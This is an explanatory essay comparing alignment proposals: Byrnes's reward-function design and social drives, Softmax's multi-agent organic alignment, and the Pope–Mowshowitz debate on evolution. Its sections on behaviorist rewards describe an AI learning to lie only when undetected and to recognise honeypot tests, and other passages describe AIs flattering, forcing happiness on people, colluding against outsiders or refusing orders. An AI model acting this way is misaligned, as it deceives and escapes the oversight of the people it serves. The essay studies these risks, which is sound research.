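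Dai's other objection applies when people disagree about what cooperation requires. He values doing what is right and doing philosophy well, and even professional philosophers cannot agree on what either means. Human text contains many rival accounts, and Dai asks how anyone can make sure that an AI trained on it learns to value the right one. "Do not cheat your partner" is an easy concept, but a fair division of a river is harder to define if one village settled there first, another has more children and a third built the dam. Human writing contains good arguments for all three villages, so even if a model understood every argument, someone would still have to decide which division to reward.

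## The view that everything depends on the reward function

Steven Byrnes thinks that whether a mind becomes kind depends on which events reward it during its life, not on evolution or training as such. Evolution produced kind people because it gave them brains that find other people's happiness and good opinion rewarding. Training could produce a kind AI if developers wrote a reward function that did a similar job, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one yet.

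He is mostly thinking of a type of AI that nobody has built. It would learn from rewards and plan ahead in the way he believes the human brain does, whereas language models get many of their abilities from predicting text. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says he is one of a small group of researchers who expect the field to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement.

### What makes other people's feelings rewarding

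In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a reward as a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese causes reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward. An innate drive is a circuit that sends such signals, and Byrnes thinks humans have dozens of these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his model, desires are learned. If a thought is active just before a reward arrives, the thing it is about starts to seem good in itself, which is how someone can come to want world peace.

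Desires fade when they stop predicting reward. A boy who gets biscuits from a neighbor will look forward to visiting her, but if the biscuits stop and nothing else about the visits is pleasant, he will lose interest. So if people care about others all their lives, something in their brains must keep rewarding them for it. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that responds to how another person seems to feel. Its effect depends on whether that person seems like a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you:

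| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their happiness | Approval Reward: you enjoy their good opinion |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy picking a fight |

The circuit is a hypothesis that Byrnes reached by asking what the brain would need to produce human social behavior, given his beliefs about how it learns. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy, and he accepts that several circuits could do what he attributes to one. His argument about AI depends only on the broader claim that the brain rewards people for some of their thoughts about others. That is also a hypothesis, but it fits everyday experience fairly well.

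Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to see, which gives people a reason to relieve it, but also a reason to look away or decide that the friend is fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps looking. Part of his answer is that people like to imagine how compassionate they seem. Sympathy Reward can also push people to override a friend's wishes, for instance by slipping an antidepressant into his drink. A powerful AI with this drive and no other social motive might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin.

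Approval Reward discourages drugging people for their own good, since people dislike anyone who does that to them. It leads people to help their friends, follow the norms of those they admire, and avoid blame, but also to flatter, claim too much credit, and hide bad news.

People can get Approval Reward even when nobody is watching. Byrnes compares this to fear of a spider. If a woman felt alarm only while she could see a large spider, she would learn to close her eyes to feel better. In fact she stays alarmed with her eyes closed, because she believes the spider is still there. Byrnes thinks the brain likewise sends a weak reward when people imagine that someone they admire would be pleased with them. They experience this as pride. He would not be surprised if this happened to a typical person 10,000 times a day, though that is a guess.

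### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) uses a small computer experiment to show what happens when social rewards stop, and how an internal substitute can keep the behavior going. An agent is trained to walk to a green square on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward and receives 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver whenever it reaches the square, so a route with four forward steps earns a net 0.22. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. The same walk now loses 0.18 points, and the agent soon stops going to the square.

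Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict her rewards from the agent's situation and action. Once she leaves, its predictions take the place of her rewards. If P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, the agent's total reward is

U = R_environment + P × R_caregiver + (1 − P) × R_internal

With this addition, the agent kept reaching the square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn from its internal rewards in new places. After training with one obstacle, these agents practiced with five. They did better than agents that had stopped learning, and their results did not differ significantly from those of agents that still had the caregiver's real rewards.

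In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached the goal. The agent learned to move the boulder. After the caregiver left, agents with the internal network kept helping in new grids, while agents without it stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the internal reward to the "warm glow" people feel when they help.

The internal network needed enough experience with the caregiver. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that collected internal reward, and it reached the goal less often. What the caregiver rewards also matters. A human caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, and the agent could then learn to treat moving boulders as its objective.

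These early results come from a toy world. They support the idea that a learned behavior needs continuing reward, and they show that a learned model of someone else's approval can supply that reward. But the researchers built in the network and the switch that turns it on, so the experiments do not show that an ordinary agent would internalize anything. The second player also never cheats or competes with the helper, so the agent never has to choose between its partner and a tempting gain.

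### Rewarding acts and rewarding thoughts

The internal network evaluates only the agent's actions and situation. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior or the state of the world. Examples are the score in a video game and RLHF, since the reward model in RLHF scores the text a language model produces. Byrnes thinks human social drives are different, because they respond partly to what a person is thinking.

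*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that rewards based only on behavior will eventually teach a capable agent to hide what it does. A developer can punish only the lies she detects. Suppose an honest answer earns the AI 1 point, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie loses 5. If she detects one lie in five, an AI that always lies averages 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points, which is worse than honesty. But an AI that can predict which lies she will miss can tell only those and otherwise answer honestly, averaging 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points. Raising the penalty to 500 points makes no difference to this AI, because its lies are never detected.

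Developers could set traps, offering the AI fake chances to break the rules and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes expects this to teach the AI only to recognize traps. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but will still leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate. The example shows that punishment may fail to remove an existing desire. It is weaker evidence that training would create the desire, since the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. Byrnes's account of how the desire forms assumes that the AI breaks rules early in training, at first in small and debatable ways, and finds that this brings reward.

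Byrnes doubts that an AI would be much more likely to learn "follow the rules" than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out" just because the first might be simpler. A program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a much more capable one could learn an exception for undetected lies. He grants that better monitoring would limit how much rule-breaking the AI gets away with, but thinks the AI would still want to break rules when it was sure of success.

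In 2025 he argued that language models trained with RLHF owed most of their abilities to pretraining, and that RLHF made only limited changes to them. He does not claim that RLHF has already produced models that plot to escape. He was more worried about outcome-based reinforcement learning, if developers come to rely on it for most of a model's abilities. In *Self-dialogue*, a longer version of the argument from earlier in 2025, he wrote that he had long felt confused about the question.

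*Reward Function Design* contrasts a person with an AI whose rewards depend only on what its supervisors can observe. Byrnes imagines a spirit offering him a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and, in return, give his wife a bubble tea, without anyone ever knowing. He says he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' deaths is itself unpleasant. The AI would have nothing to make that thought unpleasant.

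A reward that depends on thoughts is not necessarily safer. Some existing programs reward curiosity, which depends on what the agent already knows, and Byrnes thinks this makes AI harder to control. He also accepts that his argument about concealment applies to at least some thought-dependent rewards. An AI might learn to think in ways that the reward function misreads. People do something similar when they look away from a suffering friend and feel better.

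In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes says that future agents trained mainly by reinforcement will have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers build it in. Secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules would not produce it, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules. Language models, by contrast, often act as if they had Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Byrnes does not know whether that behavior will last as the models become more capable.

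### Two routes to pride in honesty

Even if programmers could write something like Approval Reward, they would still have to influence what the AI takes pride in. In notes published in 2026, Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the first, Bob's friends and favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it to be like them. In the second, Bob loves drinking wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire.

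Byrnes thinks the first route is risky for AI. Suppose an AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, who approves of 100 of its answers, 90 of them honest. Wanting to please Hugh fits the AI's experience better than wanting to be honest, because all 100 answers pleased him. Byrnes also thinks that coming across as honest is easier to learn than honesty, because learning to predict Hugh's reactions requires the AI to learn how it comes across to him. Experiments on language models can test whether rewarding approved behavior has this effect.

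Byrnes prefers the second route. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way. The idea is appealing but has little support, since it rests largely on his view of his own character, and he says he is still hazy about the mechanism. An AI could also dislike confusion and still be dishonest, because lying well requires an accurate picture of the world.

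### Whether pride would survive great power

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether motives that grow out of approval would last in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. His notes present the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist points out that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed, and that he imagines this because it could happen. A vastly more capable AI could find lies that nobody would detect, and then nothing would deter it from lying. If it still wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains until they adored it. Humans also tend to behave badly when they have unchecked power over others.

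The optimist replies that people care about the opinions of those who cannot catch them. For example, someone might try to live up to a cartoon character, who doesn't exist and so can't be brainwashed. Byrnes also worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, even when he knows they will think less of him. So he seems to care more about being honest than about what people think of him. On power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

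The pessimist answers that pride may need occasional reinforcement from real people, through actual praise or a real chance of getting caught. The optimist hopes that developers could find whatever creates this need and adjust it in an AI.

Byrnes concludes that some pride in virtue can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the motives are set up correctly. The human evidence is largely inconclusive. Lee did not have absolute power, as Byrnes notes, and even the most powerful people were once children who depended on others. An AI might never have that experience.

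The two social drives would also have to balance. Sympathy Reward will make the AI force happiness on people if it is too strong, and will have no effect if it is too weak. Nobody knows what the right strength would be, and there may not be one, because the drive could start to do harm before it was strong enough to do much good. Byrnes's optimist, however, infers that some strength in between must work.

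### Searching for kind agents by trial and error

Human brains are evidence that a suitable reward function exists, and evolution produced it without any understanding. Developers could copy the process by generating thousands of reward functions at random, training an agent with each, and keeping those whose agents behaved kindly. Byrnes thinks such a blind search is a bad idea.

Developers of reinforcement learning agents usually run an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes says this has worked so far but will fail once agents are capable enough to behave well until they see a chance to seize power. An evolutionary search would repeat this process on a larger scale. If it scored only behavior, it would keep agents that were good at seeming kind along with those that were kind.

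Evolution also gave humans drives that Byrnes would not want in an AI, such as bloodlust and a craving for status. He would leave out the two drives that concern enemies, although he suspects that an AI may need a little spite to understand spiteful people. A search that rewarded whatever succeeded among competing agents could easily bring such drives back.

Byrnes wants to adapt the useful human drives rather than copy them, because they may depend on a human body and upbringing. Even then, the AI's reward function would have to detect when the AI was thinking about a person's feelings. He leans toward finding those thoughts by examining the AI's internal activity, but he has no finished method.

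## The view that cooperation should be learned among many agents

When an agent learns among other learners, they may stop trading with it if it cheats them or return the favor if it helps them. Some researchers expect this experience to teach cooperation better than a hand-written reward for good behavior would. The main group pursuing the idea in 2026 is Softmax, a research company whose co-founders, according to Deep Tech Week's *Softmax*, include Emmett Shear and David Bloomin. Shear co-founded the video site Twitch and briefly ran OpenAI, and Bloomin built large software systems at Google and Facebook.

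### Why other learners make good teachers

An agent that has solved a fixed problem has little left to learn from it. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2019 that learning alongside other agents can keep giving an agent new problems, because solving one social problem often creates another. They called the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum.

Agents that learn together can give one another lessons that nobody had to design. Suppose several agents live by gathering food, and one learns to rob the others. Its victims learn to carry shields, but shields use up energy, so two of them learn to take turns on guard. The robber can then gain by posing as a guard, and the honest agents have to learn whom to trust.

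Such a series doesn't have to lead to cooperation, or even to anything new. Robbers and guards could repeat the same few tricks forever. In *Metta Learning*, a summary of a talk, Bloomin proposes giving agents a share in each other's rewards to avoid endless fighting. He expects the agents to spend less effort on learning about the simulated world and more on learning about each other's minds.

### Organic alignment

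Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes "organic alignment" as a process in which individuals that depend on each other come to share the goal of helping their group flourish. For example, a liver cell and a muscle cell do different jobs, but both help keep the body alive. Softmax wants agents to learn when to share goals and which roles to take.

Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents. If the members of a group learn to align with each other, the group would act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups. Softmax hopes to repeat this until the agents can form such groups with humans.

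The company contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Obedience works until the person or the rules are wrong, and a very capable AI will more often know better. In *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a 2025 discussion on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Shear adds that a powerful AI would be dangerous even if it obeyed perfectly, because the people giving the orders have limited wisdom. He would rather have an AI that cares about people and refuses terrible orders. Such an AI could also refuse good orders, so this approach depends on whether it really cares about people.

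In another 2025 interview, Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, Shear compares three ways of belonging to a group. A cell serves the body without knowing it. A dog knows that it belongs to a pack and seems to enjoy it. A person can also wonder whether the group is the right one and leave it for another. Shear thinks a safe AI needs at least the human kind of belonging, because groups make conflicting demands and a dog can't weigh them. He also thinks an AI would have to learn among particular people, which is very different from training one model and giving it to everyone, and come to care about wider circles through those people, as humans do through their families and towns.

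Softmax continues to write about trust. Its *Essays and research* lists *Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from.

### What the agents earn points for

Shear wants to train agents to cooperate the way developers train language models to write. Developers could not get good emails by training a network on emails alone, so they first trained it on all kinds of text and then specialized it. Similarly, Shear wants to train agents in every kind of social situation, including ones where teams form, split up or change the rules, before adapting them to a particular use.

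He most wants the agents to learn theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and how they will interpret one's own behavior. It includes foreseeing changes in oneself. For example, someone offered a pill that would turn him into a happy, murderous vampire should refuse it, even though he would be glad afterwards to have taken it. But theory of mind is as useful for deceiving people as for helping them, so it matters a great deal what the agents earn points for.

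Metta AI, the open-source project behind Softmax's early simulations, puts agents on a grid where they can see only the squares around them. They gather diamonds, turn them into energy at charging stations and use the energy at a "heart altar" to earn rewards. Every action uses energy. An agent can freeze another for a while and steal its resources, or put up a shield, which drains energy. It can also give energy away.

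Some of the agents are kin, meaning they share rewards. Suppose A receives its own earnings plus k times B's. Helping B then increases A's total reward if k times B's gain exceeds A's loss, which is Hamilton's rule with k in place of relatedness. The game can give each pair its own kinship score, so A could be close kin to both B and C while B and C are strangers who rob each other.

Reward sharing makes this training partly direct, since the designers include another agent's gain in A's reward. Reward sharing resembles Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, except that it responds to the other agent's points instead of its feelings. Between strangers, k is zero, so an agent will learn to help only when helping eventually brings it something in return.

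A later game, Cogs vs Clips, gives each team a single score. The players, called Cogs, run a factory on an asteroid and defend it against a swarm of hostile machines. They can communicate only by moving and showing symbols such as a heart. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes how the company assigns agents to teams at random and looks for agents whose teams do unusually well. If teams average 100 points but average 120 when a certain agent is on them, that agent is probably a good teammate.

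A Cog that works hard for its team may still be selfish. Cogs vs Clips is a team game, not a social dilemma, so a Cog that wanted only points for itself would work as hard as one that cared about its team.

A platform called Coworld has since replaced Softmax's game package, according to the package's download page, PyPI's *cogames*. People and their coding agents compete on Coworld in leagues. Softmax's *Division standings* describes one game, Cogsul, in which language models negotiate, give each other Hearts and elect a Consul who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. Whoever has the most Hearts at the end wins. Players can therefore gain from betrayal, and one who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage in the last round may lose to one who breaks it. Agents need to encounter betrayal to learn to handle it, but a prize for the winner alone rewards an alliance only while it helps a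 player win, which is instrumental cooperation.

Softmax claims that the cooperation and negotiation skills agents acquire in its leagues carry over into the real world, but it offers no measurements to support this. Its description of the benchmark explains the scoring but gives no scores. The games show what Softmax hopes to teach, but they won't be evidence for organic alignment until someone reports how trained agents behaved in them, especially when the agents could gain by cheating.

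### The red button and the blue button

Softmax's argument that current language models need this kind of training starts from a poll that spread online in 2026. In it, everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. For example, if 49 people in 100 press blue, those 49 die.

Agarwal's (2026) essay for Softmax, *Red Button, Blue Button*, compares how chatbots choose between the two buttons. Models that replied quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length or had been trained heavily on formal problems more often chose red, on the grounds that red keeps you alive whatever the others do. The comparison is informal, and Agarwal warns that small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

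Choosing red isn't necessarily selfish either, because everyone also survives if everyone presses red. Agarwal accepts this and thinks the best choice is usually whatever most other people will choose, which an agent can't work out from the payoffs alone. It has to know the population it is part of.

He suspects that the quick answers repeat social habits learned from human text, while the slower ones treat the poll as a math problem and ignore everything outside the payoffs. He proposes a further stage of training, "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", that would reward agents for reasoning well about each other and for continuing to cooperate despite incentives to stop. He points out that models learned a lot about programming by reading code but became much more reliable once they could run programs and see whether they worked.

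The comparison with programming is limited because a programmer can write a test that a correct program passes, and Agarwal does not give a similar test for good cooperation. Agents that never quarrel might be cooperating well, or they might have agreed to cheat someone outside the group. A score based only on how well they get along would reward both.

### Cooperating with each other and not with people

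Agents that learned to cooperate among themselves might not extend that cooperation to humans. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* suggested that organically aligned AIs could come to see people as parasites on the larger whole.

Shear hopes instead that AIs will learn to value anything that "wants to thrive", and will see that this includes humans. Softmax also plans to add human participants to its benchmark, and people and agents already play in the same games in its leagues. This would give the agents experience with people, but only with people who could still beat them or refuse to deal with them. A much more powerful AI might need nothing from humans.

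The example of the body is less reassuring here than Softmax suggests. A body's cells descend from one fertilized egg and are almost identical genetically, so relatedness is close to 1 and selection can favor nearly any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Most of these cells also can't survive or reproduce outside the body. People and AIs have no such relatedness. Softmax makes mutual dependence a condition of organic alignment, but an AI might do perfectly well after its human partners had gone.

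Human history is a mixed precedent too. In the Complex Systems interview, Shear says that once humans had language and took over the planet, other creatures had better hope to be inside the circle that humans liked. AIs that learned to cooperate as well as humans do might also favor some creatures over others, and people would have to hope to be among those favored.

### Defection from within

Shear expects organic alignment to fail sometimes. He compares its failures to cancer, in which one part of the whole starts to grow at the expense of the rest, and the failures of control to a coup, in which the subordinate overthrows whoever is in charge. He considers an AI that tries to gain sole power over everyone else to be cancerous already.

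He thinks bodies stay healthy mainly because their cells are inclined to do their jobs. Many damaged cells kill themselves before they can become cancerous, and the immune system deals with those that don't. He compares this to society, where most people don't want to be criminals and the police handle the exceptions. The good future he describes includes an AI police force.

One critic asked him whether this depends on attack not being too much easier than defense. Suppose a society has 1,000 AIs, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of turning against the rest in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. If the others can contain a defector, the society suffers some damage and carries on. But if a single defector can release a plague that nobody can stop, the chance of catastrophe is also about 63 percent. With 100 AIs it would be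 under 10 percent, so a larger population is more dangerous where attack has the advantage.

Shear replied that a lasting whole needs both members that generally try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail. That is true of bodies, but an immune system doesn't help if the first attack is fatal. AIs also might not fail independently. A thousand copies of one model could share a flaw and defect together, and the AIs policing them might be copies of the same model. Even a population in which cooperation is very stable would be unsafe if one rare defector could destroy it.

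### Whether a synthetic tribe would become kind

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AIs trained in imitation tribes to become kind. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even a perfect copy of our ancestors' surroundings would not produce human values if gradient descent shaped the agents. Agents can live together stably in many ways, and people would welcome only some of them. Two agents might keep the peace because they like each other, because each constantly watches the other, or because each could destroy the other. A score that counts only peaceful years would not distinguish between these cases.

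Softmax can answer that it doesn't need to recreate humans, since it wants only agents that cooperate reliably and care about others. That is an easier goal, but the agents would still have to learn to care when fear or surveillance would earn the same reward. Evolution's bottom-up alignment of living things also gives Softmax little support. Another critic of Softmax points out that evolution couldn't design anything from the top down, so its use of the bottom-up method doesn't show that the method is better.

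The same critic guessed that the indirect route might still work better because, if nobody directly rewards an agent for seeming cooperative, any cooperation that appears may be more likely to be real. This seems right for human raters, but in a population the other agents also judge. They choose whom to trade with and trust, so an agent can still benefit from seeming more cooperative than it is. The other agents may be harder to fool than human raters, since they deal with the agent repeatedly and suffer when it cheats, but they can punish only the cheating they discover.

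Shear agrees with Yudkowsky that building a superhuman tool and trying to control it would kill everyone. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to dismiss the alternative of an AI that cares about people, though he admits Yudkowsky could be right about the chances of building one.

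## Does evolution's two-level structure explain its results?

Evolution selected genomes, and each genome built a brain that did its own learning. Pope thinks this two-level arrangement explains why people care so little about spreading their genes, and that human evolution is therefore a poor guide to training a network directly. It is less clear that the arrangement explains why people became kind.

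### Searching over genomes and adjusting a network

Write g for a genome and θ (theta) for everything in a brain that learning can change, such as the strengths of its connections. The genome supplies the newborn brain, θ₀, and a learning rule, U_g. At each step, the rule combines the brain's present state with its latest experience, e, to produce the next state:

θ_{t+1} = U_g(θ_t, e_t)

The small t counts the steps. After T steps the animal is an adult with the brain θ_T(g). Its fitness, F, is the average number of offspring an adult with that brain leaves. Evolution behaves roughly like a search for the g that maximizes F(θ_T(g)). The learning rule does not include F. A growing child feels hungry, lonely or proud, but she gets no signal of how many children a habit will lead her to have.

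Training a network usually has one level:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η∇S(θ_t)

Here θ holds the network's parameters, and S is its score on the current batch of examples. The gradient, ∇S, lists how fast the score would rise if each parameter increased, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the step size.

Suppose a woman decides how many meals a week, x, to share with her neighbors. Let g now be a single number, set by her genes, for how much she enjoys their gratitude. Sharing gets more tiresome the more she does it, so her reward is gx − x², and she learns by trial and error that she is happiest at x = g/2. If people who share three meals leave the most children, selection will make g = 6 common. Her granddaughter inherits g = 6 and also shares three meals because she enjoys that most, even though she grows up in a city where sharing one would be best for her fitness.

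A developer who wants a program to share three meals can score x itself, with S = −(x − 3)². If the program starts by sharing nothing, the gradient is 6, so a step with η = 0.1 raises x to 0.6, and the next to 1.08. If the developer later decides that one meal is better, she changes the score, and further training moves x toward one. The woman shares because she enjoys gratitude, but we can't determine from the equations why the program does.

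### A billion learning steps per generation

Pope quantified the gap between the two levels in a 2023 essay, "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn". Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden, broad jump in an AI's abilities, after which its good behavior does not persist. He treats humans as the precedent because their abilities grew explosively and humans used those abilities for many things besides reproduction.

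Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative. Twenty years contain about 631 million seconds, so a person goes through about 1.26 billion inner steps of learning for each outer step of selection. Before culture, Pope argues, death erased what each animal had learned. If teaching and imitation then preserved even one ten-thousandth of that learning, each generation would inherit about 126,000 steps' worth, compared with one step of selection. He thinks this explains the explosion in human abilities without requiring individual brains to have suddenly improved.

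AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of millions of small ones. Pope mentions a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on its inner level as on its outer level. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner level.

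The steps in these counts are very different. One outer step selects among the genes of a whole population, while one inner step may slightly strengthen a few connections. Still, Pope's point depends little on his guess about how often the brain updates, because even one update a day would give 7,305 inner steps per generation.

### How fast selection can shape a genome

A human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemical letters. Each letter holds 2 bits, so the genome can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik think it probably contains far less, since much of the sequence is partly random. They count only what selection has determined. If selection fixes 1,000 letters and leaves the rest to chance, the genome contains 2,000 bits by this measure.

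Selection also adds information slowly. Whether an animal survived is a yes-or-no fact, so it carries at most one bit, and only if half the population survives. If a pair of parents has N offspring and two survive, selection is usually estimated to add at most log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16, the example in Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*.

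In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends this limit, which he derived in 1995. He measures information by what shows up in a species' bodies and behavior. For example, a species that goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue gains one bit. All traits share the total, so he expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation.

The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. The population can gain up to about one bit per generation without sex, and about √G bits with it.

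When G = 10,000, random genomes have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 5,040, and so do their children. Since each child gets a mixture of two parents' bits, the children differ from each other almost as much as the previous generation did before selection, and the next round of selection can add a similar amount. If the parents only cloned themselves, selection would soon use up these differences. For a genome of 100 million bits, Worden's rough figure for humans, √G is 10,000 bits per generation.

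Worden replies that the benefits of good genes do not simply add up. If a cell needs ten enzymes in a chain and one is broken, MacKay's model gives it nine points out of ten, but the chain does not work at all. Worden admits that his own proof is not rigorous. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* lists the favorable conditions that the square-root result also depends on: random mating, perfect selection and many new beneficial mutations. A review, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), repeats MacKay's comparison for the case where only animals above a cutoff breed.

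Hledík and colleagues give some support to each side. Many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each gene. That is closer to MacKay's picture than to the chain of enzymes. They also prove a more general limit, which rises with population size and variation in fitness. If only the fitter half can breed, each choice of a parent adds at most one bit, so a population of 1,000 in which every child has two parents can gain at most 2,000 bits per generation, and may gain far fewer.

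Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that a simple simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that halving the mutation rate let selection maintain four times as much genetic information. Yudkowsky wrote that if this held generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

The size of the limit matters if kindness evolved because genes had little room to encode anything more calculating. Two million years is about 100,000 generations of 20 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 100,000 bits to the design of the brain, which is 12.5 kilobytes, or about 2,000 words of text. Anything new in human social drives would have had to fit within that. If MacKay's rate applied even occasionally, there was room for much more. The genome's total size of 750 megabytes is therefore a poor guide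 to how tight the limit was.

### What a gradient does with one bit

A human rater who picks the better of two replies also supplies at most one bit, so a hundred thousand choices supply at most 12.5 kilobytes, the same as Worden's limit for two million years of brain evolution. Reward models can score any number of further replies, but those scores add no information about the raters.

Gradient descent uses each bit of information better than selection does. A survivor passes on all its genes, including useless ones, and selection needs many generations to separate them from the useful ones. Gradient descent computes a separate adjustment for every parameter on each batch, which means billions of adjustments in a large network. In a network with a billion parameters, a small step in a random direction changes the score, on average, only about one forty-thousandth as much as an equally long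 step along the gradient.

Pope calls gradient descent "whitebox" optimization because it uses the network's internal numbers, whereas "blackbox" optimization uses only the results. He argues that whitebox optimization gives better control over a system even if the person using it doesn't understand how the system works inside. He is right about control over the score, but whitebox optimization doesn't help the developer find out what goals the network has learned.

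Demonstrations can supply far more information than ratings. If a model chooses each fragment of text from 65,536 possibilities, learning which one a person wrote can supply up to 16 bits, so a reply of 500 fragments can supply up to 8,000 bits. The real figure is much lower because most text is fairly predictable, but an example of someone settling a quarrel can still teach a network much more about how to do it than a rater's choice between two attempts.

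Developers also select among models. If they train 20 versions and release the one that behaves best, their choice supplies at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. This selection resembles evolution's outer search, but it contributes very little compared with the training within each version.

### Whether the human case is still evidence

Pope concludes that human history should not affect predictions of a sharp left turn in AI. He compares repeating what happened to humans, for the same reasons, to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. He writes that a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose goals leave out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

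The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that an inner learner that arose by accident would be just as dangerous as one created deliberately. He also sees no need for a ratio of billions, because the inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters, as long as supervision is too weak to control it.

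Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human case, not every way an AI could go wrong. That answers the objection but narrows his conclusion, because an AI could come to want something other than cooperation for reasons unrelated to human evolution.

Mowshowitz also thinks that if civilization had developed slowly and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to become more optimistic about AI. What actually happened should therefore make us less optimistic.

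The disagreement comes down to a ratio of two probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that capable learners generally come to pursue something other than what the outer process selected for, and let O be the observation that humans did so. Bayes' rule gives the odds on H after seeing O:

new odds = old odds × P(O | H) / P(O | not H)

Pope thinks evolution's structure made O almost certain whether or not H is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds of H hardly change. Someone who thinks O had only an even chance without H gets a ratio of 2, and would raise a 20 percent belief in H to 33 percent. Mowshowitz accepts that an inevitable outcome is not evidence, but adds that the reasons weren't obvious to most people until they had seen the result. Pope has the stronger argument on the narrow question of fitness, because a learner that is never rewarded for fitness itself will predictably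 care about other things.

Pope adds that each person today is a new learner who grows up with new data, like the granddaughter in the city, rather than an ancient human who finished training and then moved to a new environment. Mowshowitz does not find this comforting, because if values depend so heavily on the details of training, they may change whenever developers train a more capable system with different data and methods. A developer with one cooperative model would then have to check its successor just as carefully.

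### Culture as a further level

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in "We don't understand what happened with culture enough" that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals passed on what they had learned long before humans did. They teach and imitate, and beavers leave dams for their young. About 10 percent of the neurons in parts of a monkey's brain respond similarly when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. Kulveit finds it odd that animals didn't evolve to pass on more of their learning if doing so would have helped so much.

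He imagines a world in which repeating exactly the right 128 bits casts a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50 percent. People in that world might be able to pass on 128 bits for a million years before anyone finds the right ones. Human culture may have begun similarly, with a discovery rather than an increase in how much information people could pass on. It then became a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain much faster than genes spread.

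One reader called this objection a nitpick because none of those older channels comes close to speech or lets each generation improve on what the last one knew. That reply supports a weaker version of Pope's account, in which animals passed on some learning but could not build on it. But it does not show that the improved channel caused the explosion, and Pope needs to know the cause before he can say that AI training lacks it.

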